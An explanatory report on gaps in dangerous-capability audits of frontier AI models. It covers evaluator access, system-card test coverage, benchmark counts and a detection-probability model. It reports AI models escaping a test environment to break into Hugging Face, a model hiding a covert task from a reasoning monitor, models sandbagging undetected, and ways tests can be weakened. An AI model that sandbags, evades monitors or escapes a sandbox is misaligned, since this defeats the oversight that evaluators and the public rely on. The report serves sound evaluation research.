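# Audit coverage gaps and deterrence when only some dangerous AI capabilities are tested

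## What a dangerous-capability audit is and what can be left out of it

The companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm. For example, a model might break into computer networks without human guidance or help an untrained person make a biological weapon. An audit is an examination of the model or its developer by an outside party that ends with a stated conclusion.

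The coverage of an audit is the set of capabilities, model versions and conditions of use that the auditors examined. Auditors never examine everything, and a coverage gap is a capability, version or condition that could matter but that they did not examine. Gaps matter because nobody guards against dangers that haven't been found. Also, a developer that knows in advance what the auditors will not examine can use the gap to hide something from them.

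In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" in a stricter sense, to mean a rigorous check of a company's safety claims and practices by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. They wrote that such auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted at least one recent review as an early example at their lowest level of assurance. Various looser arrangements did exist, and those are also audits in the ordinary sense of the word.

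### What a test measures

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Many impressive skills are harmless by this definition. The constraints also depend on who is using the model. A novice may lack laboratory skill that a state weapons programme already has, so a model that supplies it can be dangerous when the novice uses it but make almost no difference to the programme.

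An audit's result also depends on which step the testers pick. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, researchers found that access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Both are tests of biological capability, but someone who ran only the first would think the danger greater than someone who ran only the second.

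Testers have roughly three methods. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, presents them in order of increasing cost. Testers can compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that they already consider safe. If the new model is too strong for that comparison to be conclusive, they can ask experts which step stops most would-be attackers, and test whether the model gets people past it. Or they can have novices attempt a safe simulation of a long stretch of the attack, with and without the model, and compare the success rates.

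The cheaper tests are mostly benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions. A recent one, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harmful purposes. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it with the US government's testing institute and ran about 30 models on it. The best model got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale kept the questions private because a model that has been trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested.

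To decide what to do about a score of 67%, someone needs a capability threshold, which is the level at which a law or a company policy requires safeguards, delay or restriction. Several developers have published policies with such thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Above the threshold, some policies prescribe particular safeguards, and others call for a second assessment, with safeguards in place, before the developer may release the model.

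Thresholds are stated in words, so somebody has to judge whether a numerical test result meets them. Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit. This gives a developer that would prefer to be under the threshold some room to conclude that it is, even without dishonesty.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the most a model can do, using prompting, tools or further training. This effort is called elicitation. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses every question on a weapons test will score zero however much chemistry it has learned. Good testers therefore ask for a version without the refusals, give it the software an attacker would give it, and may train it further on the task.

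Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can only establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or another week of training. For misuse by humans, they concede that testers need only be better than attackers at drawing the ability out, which is possible in principle if the testers have model versions and tools that the attackers can't get. They doubt that current testing meets even this standard.

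### Who does the testing, and on what terms

The developer's own staff have the best access, but they work for a company that wants to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Auditors often start from the staff's work, although it isn't itself an audit.

The outside evaluators are a few private organizations, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and a few government institutes, chiefly in Britain and the United States. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs. They worked under confidential one-off contracts that lasted a few weeks at most and sometimes only days. A handful had more access. METR, for example, received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees, for its review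 of an Anthropic risk report in 2025.

The terms of access loosened in the autumn of 2026, after a security incident that July. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR had begun doing so. Six METR employees have hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

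SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but on weaker terms. It has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So the evaluator with the best access is not the one assigned to biological weapons, although Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics thought the arrangement fell short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI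 replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that assessors may ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shared the complaint but thought the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

The scope of the four firms' work matters as much as their access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will assess alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and whether monitoring would catch it if it didn't. This work is useful, but as ITPro describes it, none of it measures how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Auditors can have deep access to a model and still leave large gaps in which dangerous capabilities they test.

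Government institutes are only a partial remedy, even though they don't sell models. The American one, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. The Associated Press also reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that White House officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report to them informally. Developers take part by choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies under examination still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate.

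### Where coverage runs out

The most obvious gap is a capability that nobody tests. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes as covering hacking. Hacking tests alone would not show whether a model could coach a novice through making a chemical weapon. It is hard for outsiders to check whether the framework covers more than hacking, since the White House had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other capabilities are left out because nobody foresees them. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has also trained on genomic data and spots biological threats that human experts miss, a capability for which nobody would have written a test.

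Auditors can also test a capability badly. The standard example is from 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, exploited 5% of a set of buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of programming flaw, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An auditor could truthfully have recorded cyber capabilities as tested after either result. Barnett and Thiergart, who describe this example, acknowledge that newer models may depend less on such software, so gaps this large may have become rarer.

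An audit may also cover only some versions of a model. When the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, examined GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it did not have the final version. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recalls that the center said a reliable judgment would require access to that version and further training of the model by the center itself. More recently, evaluators have often seen only the final version, shortly before release, and learned nothing about earlier versions or how the company used them internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do the embedded work, so it isn't neutral, but the CSIS timeline supports its argument by showing that models still in training were already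 using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the attack.

Finally, results become outdated. Brundage and colleagues call most current assessments one-off snapshots, and warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Some developers have updated a model during the test period, which invalidated evaluators' earlier results. A result can also become outdated when the model stays the same, as it did when GPT-4 Turbo's score went from 5% to 71%.

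### Concealment, sandbagging and honest error

None of these gaps is evidence of bad faith. Concealment is something a developer does on purpose, and it takes three forms.

The developer's staff may find a capability in their own tests, dislike the result, and leave it out of the report or understate it. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders who rely on public information can rarely tell whether a company has done this.

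A developer may also weaken the test. It can give auditors a version of the model that refuses their requests, deny them tools, or give them three days for a job that needs a month. It can also train the model to do badly on the questions it expects auditors to ask. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and here the developer causes it.

A company may also choose not to test for a dangerous capability. If it suspects that its model would help novices in a laboratory, it can decline to pay for the laboratory trial. It then has no damaging result to hide and can truthfully say that it has seen no evidence of danger. I suspect this is the most tempting form of omission, because on paper it looks the same as ordinary prioritising.

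A model can also sandbag without any instruction from the developer. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that recognises a hacking test and performs poorly on it to hide what it can do, which deceives the developer too. Much of what goes wrong in testing involves no deceit. Software faults may appear only after hours of running, the number of queries may be strictly limited, and evaluators may have a fraction of the developer's computing budget.

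To an outsider, a low score looks the same whether it results from an honest mistake or from deliberate concealment. The difference matters because the prospect of punishment can deter concealment but not honest mistakes. Brundage and colleagues borrow this distinction between error and fraud from financial auditing, and they note that audits in that field have a weak record of detecting fraud.

### The chance of being caught

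Suppose a developer is hiding one of its model's capabilities. An audit will expose it only if the auditors test for that capability and the test reveals it. The chance that they test for it is the selection probability, *c*. If they do, the chance that the test reveals it is the test sensitivity, *d*. The chance that the audit catches the developer is therefore *cd*.

The secret may also come out some other way. An employee talks, an outside researcher stumbles on it, or the model does something in public. (The world learned a good deal about what OpenAI's models could do from the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody has to suppose that OpenAI was hiding it.) The chance of exposure without the audit is outside detection, *q*. The developer gets away with it only if the audit misses the capability and nothing else exposes it, so the overall detection probability is

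*p* = 1 − (1 − *cd*)(1 − *q*)

With made-up values of 0.5 for *c*, 0.6 for *d* and 0.1 for *q*, the arithmetic is

*p* = 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.6)(1 − 0.1) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37

or a little better than one chance in three. Whether that is enough to keep a developer honest depends on what it stands to gain and lose. The formula assumes that the two routes are independent. If audits and outsiders tend to catch the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones, the true figure is lower.

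Tests lower *d* if they are shallow, use the wrong version of the model, or took place too long ago. A model that sandbags on its own initiative also lowers *d*. Leaving a capability off the list sets *c* to 0, so the quality of the test no longer matters and *p* drops to *q*, which is 0.1 in this example.

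## Which dangerous capabilities are tested today

Most of what outsiders know about capability testing comes from system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a fair guide to what a leading developer tests now, because it came out on 3 September with what OpenAI calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed. The table lists dangerous capabilities by whether OpenAI reports a test of Astra, who ran it and whether the results are public. Someone may still have run a test where an entry is marked "Not found".

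| Capability | Test of Astra reported? | Who ran it | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, eight current tests | OpenAI, partly with outside question sets | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Separate test not found; biology tests stand in | Not found | Not found |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Hacking | Yes | OpenAI, with expert assessments | Yes |
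| AI self-improvement | Yes, but details of the tests not found | OpenAI | Conclusion only; scores not found |
| Evading human oversight | Yes | OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute | Yes |
| Sandbagging | Yes | OpenAI | Yes |
| Self-replication | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Not found | Not found | Not found |

OpenAI sorts its biology tests by two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

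Four tests bear on the High rating, and all of them cover laboratory work. Astra correctly answered 56% of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, well above the 31% that OpenAI treats as strong expert performance. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it got 41%, below the experts' 54%. OpenAI also built a set of 60 questions with a firm called Gryphon Scientific about know-how that people normally pick up only by doing the work. Astra got 63% of those right, below the 80% threshold, but it refused to answer many of them. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound, which raises the score to 90%, so whether Astra passed this test depends on how refusals are treated. By OpenAI's count, Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution.

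Astra did not reach Critical on any of the four tests for that threshold. The tests involve making predictions, such as how a small change to a protein will affect its function. None of them measures the separate skill of carrying out an engineering cycle unaided.

OpenAI's High rating covers both chemistry and biology, but every test on its list is biological. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both fields. This is a sensible way to ration effort if a model's chemistry and biology improve together, but otherwise the tests could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry. The expert probing and outside testing that OpenAI also mentions may partly fill this gap, and the DualChem questions described earlier would be another way to test chemistry.

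The published evidence on hacking points towards danger. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal tests and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical. By the release in September, it had decided that Astra had reached Critical because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitBench will be of little use for measuring Astra's successors, since a stronger model can't score higher than 100%.

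OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade oversight. In one test, it gave the model an ordinary programming job in an isolated copy of parts of OpenAI's own systems and told it to secretly carry out a second task, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding the second task from a monitor that read only its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It almost never evaded a specialised monitor that could also see its actions. In a separate test, OpenAI told Astra to sandbag (deliberately underperform) on questions about dangerous knowledge without being noticed. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers.

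There is less outside evidence on oversight. The UK institute ran four tests, including one of how well Astra can control the wording of its own reasoning. Astra followed the testers' constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its agentic tests, in which a model acts over many steps with tools. It did not directly test whether Astra gets past monitors, and it makes no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall. A "yes" in the table for evading oversight therefore covers quite different amounts of work by the developer and by outside testers.

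### The other developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared what eight developers had each published about one of their 2025 models, and recorded "Not Mentioned" where it found nothing.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biology only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
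| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Mainly biology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, also nuclear and radiological | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes, without details | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
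| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All five American companies reported tests for biology and hacking, but only three reported testing whether a model can do AI research. The three Chinese developers reported nothing in any of the four columns of the Institute's comparison. The comparison doesn't cover any of these developers' late-2026 models, so this report counts current testing by Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers as not found, which doesn't mean their models are untested.

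Developers ran most of these tests themselves, with some outside help. SecureBio tested GPT-5's biological capabilities, and the UK institute and Apollo Research helped repeat Anthropic's misalignment tests. The Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final tests on the version they released, which closes one of the gaps that auditing an earlier version would leave.

A "yes" in this table can mean very little. Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to see whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out attacks with such weapons, but it didn't disclose the method or scope. xAI used a text-only version of SecureBio's virology test, which normally includes images. Google DeepMind tested Gemini's ability to do AI research on five tasks from RE-Bench and left out two others because of security concerns about internet access, which is a reasonable decision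 but still leaves a gap in coverage.

### What the public benchmarks cover

Another way to look for gaps is to take a list of worrying capabilities and count the questions that test each. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025) did this with the list in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do).

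The researchers noted which benchmarks appeared in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by the capabilities and propensities each one tests. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts and used the one that agreed with them best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

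Most of the questions turned out to concern propensities, above all the tendency to make things up. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions bore on that, and 31.2% on unreliable performance. (A question can count under several headings.) Few bore on dangerous capabilities:

| Capability in the EU list | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
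| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The zeros depend heavily on which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues included. They left out coding benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, but the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI both used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in their 2025 tests of AI-research ability. SecureBio's biology tests are also missing, although the researchers' own survey lists them as in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. The benchmarks they searched were general exams and tests of social bias, so it is unsurprising that they found only 17 questions about weapons of mass destruction.

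The labelling also has a weakness, because if the benchmarks contain practically no questions on evading oversight, the sample of 597 can hardly have contained any, and the comparison with experts couldn't show whether Gemini would recognise one. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a good deal of labelling error, and they note that their method tends to be generous because it counts even incidental coverage. The labelling weakness probably matters less than the choice of benchmarks, since MMLU is an unlikely place to find a question on self-replication.

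In mid-2025, a developer could run the best-known public benchmarks, report scores on nearly 200,000 questions, and learn nothing about whether its model could escape control. OpenAI has since tested Astra for evading oversight in several ways and rated it for self-improvement. Its test involving the transfer of protected weights is also related to something a self-replicating model would need to do. But the programming test with the secret second task runs on a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems, so outsiders can't simply run it on another company's model as they can with MMLU.

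### What readers can learn from a published score

Biology is the best-covered danger in both tables, and two studies from 2025 looked at how good that coverage was. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, examined the biology tests of eight developers in June of that year. Anthropic had reported ten for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI four for its models o3 and o4-mini. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had, to the authors' knowledge, released no information about whether they had done any. (Grok-4's model card, which came out that August, moved xAI off this list.)

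About 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were automatically marked benchmarks. Three public benchmarks appeared most often, and models had already approached the top score on all but one, SecureBio's virology test. Ho and Berg thought this test was by far the most informative because it covers practical troubleshooting that people can't look up. Expert virologists average 22% on its questions in their own specialities, even with internet access.

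Ho and Berg took a low score on these benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they found a high score ambiguous because answering questions doesn't involve handling live material or getting access to a laboratory. Given Barnett and Thiergart's point about lower bounds, though, a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one.

Most of the other tests were too opaque to judge. In an Anthropic trial, people planned the acquisition of a biological weapon with and without its model. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, which Ho and Berg note is 125%. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range. Ho and Berg accept that some details must stay secret to avoid helping attackers, but doubt that the score range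 is one of them. They also point out that developers have a reason to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings safeguards that slow the product down.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but no good grounds for ruling it out either. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in turning on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They hoped for trials in real laboratories, and researchers have since run some, including the one described earlier and those OpenAI mentions in its account of Astra.

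*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines line by line the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs in order to interpret a test of chemical or biological capability. For most tests, two of the three researchers judged each item independently, and all three settled disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

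Of the 23 items in their tally, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and eight were fully met. The reports met far fewer items for any individual test. Gemini's report met at most five of 19 applicable items for any test, Claude's met at most 11 of 23, and o3's met between eight of 22 and 11 of 20 for the two tests that the authors single out. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, because the authors chose reports with enough detail to compare.

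Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which made the result look like steady progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test. Google DeepMind nevertheless placed Gemini below its alert threshold for such weapons. It may have had good reasons, but readers could not have worked them out from those scores alone.

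The other example is o3's result on SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as an older model, o1. SecureBio's recommended version requires the model to find every correct statement, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version hid a real improvement, though nothing suggests that OpenAI chose it for that reason, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after o3's report. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had switched to the harder version, and it now states the number of questions, the experts' scores and the threshold. So at least one developer has closed some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. We found no information on whether other developers have done the same.

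### Why counting tests overstates coverage

A capability with eleven tests may not have better coverage than one with three. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to look at the tests before counting them.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Part of the argument was that Gemini lacked sufficient situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. The evidence was that the model mostly failed eleven tests of this awareness.

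Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found that nine of the eleven tests used the same puzzle, in which the model cannot finish its task unless it notices that it must change a configuration file. One of the remaining two tests involves a broken tool, and the other involves information in log files. The reviewers estimated that the eleven tests amounted to about three distinct ones.

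Suppose, for illustration, that a model has the ability and each distinct kind of test has an even chance of revealing it. Eleven independent tests would all miss it about once in 2,000 times, while three would all miss it one time in eight. The combined test sensitivity in the detection formula, *d*, therefore falls from 0.9995 to 0.875. Nine versions of one puzzle are somewhat better than a single test, since a model might overlook one configuration file and spot another, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. But adding a tenth version would raise *d* much less than adding a different kind of test.

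Barrett and colleagues also point out that a model could fail the puzzle through lack of persistence or clumsiness with tools, even if it was fully aware of its situation. Each test also took place in a single session, so it would miss awareness that builds up over several. They concluded that the results were moderately good evidence that Gemini doesn't reliably complete the tasks in these tests, and weak evidence that it lacks the awareness that would matter in use. They had similar doubts about five tests of stealth, and thought only two of them meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim.

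The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's opposite bias, and reviewers with that aim tend to find faults. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case for any real decision or meant it as research. Neither point much weakens the count of nine in eleven, which anyone can check because DeepMind released the tests. The reviewers praised the company for releasing the tests and thought its safety case was more explicit than most. Less open developers may well have the same problem without outsiders being able to see it.

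OpenAI's four High tests for biology differ in format and subject, but all ask about troubleshooting or practical know-how in a laboratory, so they probably provide less evidence than four independent tests would. Counts of benchmark questions can overstate coverage even more. Prandi and colleagues calculated that 88.2% of their benchmark questions bear on the risk of harmful manipulation, but that figure includes every question about made-up facts, social bias and several other things. Only 642 of the 171,846 questions test manipulation itself.

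### Tests that nobody publishes

Developers and governments also run confidential tests, as Prandi and colleagues acknowledge, naming METR and Apollo Research. They reply that tests outside any public system of accountability only confirm the gap they describe. That is a fair reply if the question is what a developer can prove to the public, but it doesn't help if the question is what somebody has tested. On that second question, confidential testing weakens their study more than any other objection does. The zeros they report come from six public benchmarks and can't establish that a capability went untested, especially as OpenAI and Anthropic were already using specialised tests that the six did not include.

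This objection applies less to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which draws on whatever developers chose to report, including private tests. It affects only the "Not Mentioned" cells, because DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba may have run tests without reporting them. The companies that Ho and Berg list as having published no biology tests may also have run some privately. The objection applies less to Ho and Berg's complaint about opaque methods, which concerns what readers can learn, although an unpublished method may be a good one.

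The objection hardly affects the findings of Reed and colleagues, because they studied what the reports contain. They note that several developers give national institutes details that the public doesn't get. The same is true of the review of DeepMind's safety case. Secret tests might have strengthened the company's overall evidence, but nine versions of one puzzle would still not be nine different tests.

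For deterrence, a confidential test can be as good as a public one, or better. A developer that expects to be tested confidentially has reason to be careful even if the public never hears about it. But a test that a developer runs on itself and keeps secret does not raise the selection probability, *c*, and the developer learns from it what there is to hide.

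## How likely a test is to find a hidden capability

The test sensitivity, *d*, is the chance that auditors who test for a capability will expose a developer that hides it. So far *d* has been a made-up number. In practice it depends on the highest level of danger the tests cover, whether the model is trying to do well, whether the auditors can see enough to find the capability, and whether they are free to report it.

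### Tests ordered by severity

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the first of these mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place every test on a single scale, *y*, according to the severity of the danger it can detect. A test low on the scale might check whether an AI model can explain a hazard in general terms, and one near the top might check whether it can guide a novice through a whole attack. The AI model being tested has a true level on this scale, which the auditors don't know. It always fails tests above that level, and tests below that level may or may not detect what it can do.

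The sensitivity function, *r*(*y*), describes how good the tests are at each point on the scale. In a narrow slice of the scale, the chance that the tests reveal the ability is roughly *r*(*y*) times the width of the slice. If *r* is 2, for example, the tests have about a 20% chance of revealing the ability in a slice 0.1 wide. The auditors' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. This matches how evaluators reason, since one success at a very dangerous task is alarming even if the model failed several easier ones.

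For the estimate to come out no higher than some level *y*, the tests in every slice between *y* and the true level have to miss. Multiplying together the chances of a miss in all those slices, and letting the slices become very thin, gives

*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to the true level

where *F*(*y*) is the probability that the estimate is *y* or lower. The integral is just the total amount of testing between the two points. The chance that auditors discover that a model has passed a capability threshold at *y* is therefore 1 − *F*(*y*), and this is *d* for that threshold.

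If a model's true level is 5 and the auditors have good tests from 0 to 3, with *r* = 2, but none above 3, their estimate can never exceed 3 and averages about 2.5, half the true level. If the capability threshold is at 4, they will never find out that the model has passed it. If they add weaker tests above 3, with *r* = 1, only the stretch from 4 to 5 counts towards detecting the threshold, so the integral is 1 and *d* is 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63. The table adds two variations.

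| *r* from 0 to 3 | *r* above 3 | Average estimate (true level 5) | Chance of detecting a threshold at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.86 |

In the second row, the auditors double the sensitivity of their easier tests, but this does not improve detection at the threshold. Adding more questions from a benchmark that models already ace has much the same result. Going from the first row to the third raises the overall detection probability from 0.10 to 0.38, using the earlier values of 0.5 for selection and 0.1 for outside detection.

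The formula also implies that tests tend to catch dangerous models late. With *r* = 1, a model just past the threshold, at 4.1, has about a 10% chance of being detected. At level 6 the chance is 86%, but by then the model is well past the point where someone was supposed to act.

Bova and colleagues worked through several cases on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per period. Weak tests spread evenly over the whole scale missed just under 10% of threshold crossings and detected the rest 1.5 periods late on average. Tests four times as sensitive cut the delay to half a period. The researchers then assumed that evaluators had run out of money for hard tests, so sensitivity fell almost to zero above 6. The strong tests still missed only about 10% of crossings, but the weak ones now missed 40%. When the threshold was above the point where sensitivity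 fell, both sets missed more than 80%. Weak tests that cover the whole scale therefore miss about as few crossings as strong tests that stop just past the threshold, although they detect them later.

If auditors put all their effort into tests for the most severe dangers, they will badly underestimate how dangerous the model is until it is already very dangerous, and then their estimate will jump suddenly. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current level of danger and tests well beyond it.

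All these numbers are illustrative, and the model is simplified. It puts capability on a single scale, but a real system may be very good at planning an attack and very bad at troubleshooting the laboratory work, and no single scale ranks hacking against chemistry. It estimates only a lower bound, because it assumes that tests never give false alarms. It also treats the results of newly added tests as independent of the old ones, so nine versions of one puzzle would count as nine tests. Nobody knows what *r* is for any actual set of tests, and Bova and colleagues concede that measuring it accurately will usually be hard. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative about anything beyond the settings of the test.

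For deterrence, though, the model's biggest omission is that nobody in it tries to hide anything. Sensitivity depends only on how much the evaluators invest. A developer that knows the threshold has to weaken only the tests above it. If it could reduce *r* in the upper range of the example from 1 to 0.2, *d* would fall from 0.63 to 0.18. The easier tests would work as before, so the auditors would see nothing odd in them.

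### Finding a model that underperforms on purpose

The best evidence on whether a developer could weaken tests that much comes from a contest that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Three were honest and two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on at least one test. A blue team of three or four people acted as auditors. They received the models and their test scores, and had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was.

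In a practice round with five simpler models, reading the models' answers and varying the prompts mostly worked, although one sandbagger went undetected. In the real game, after 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. It had missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging.

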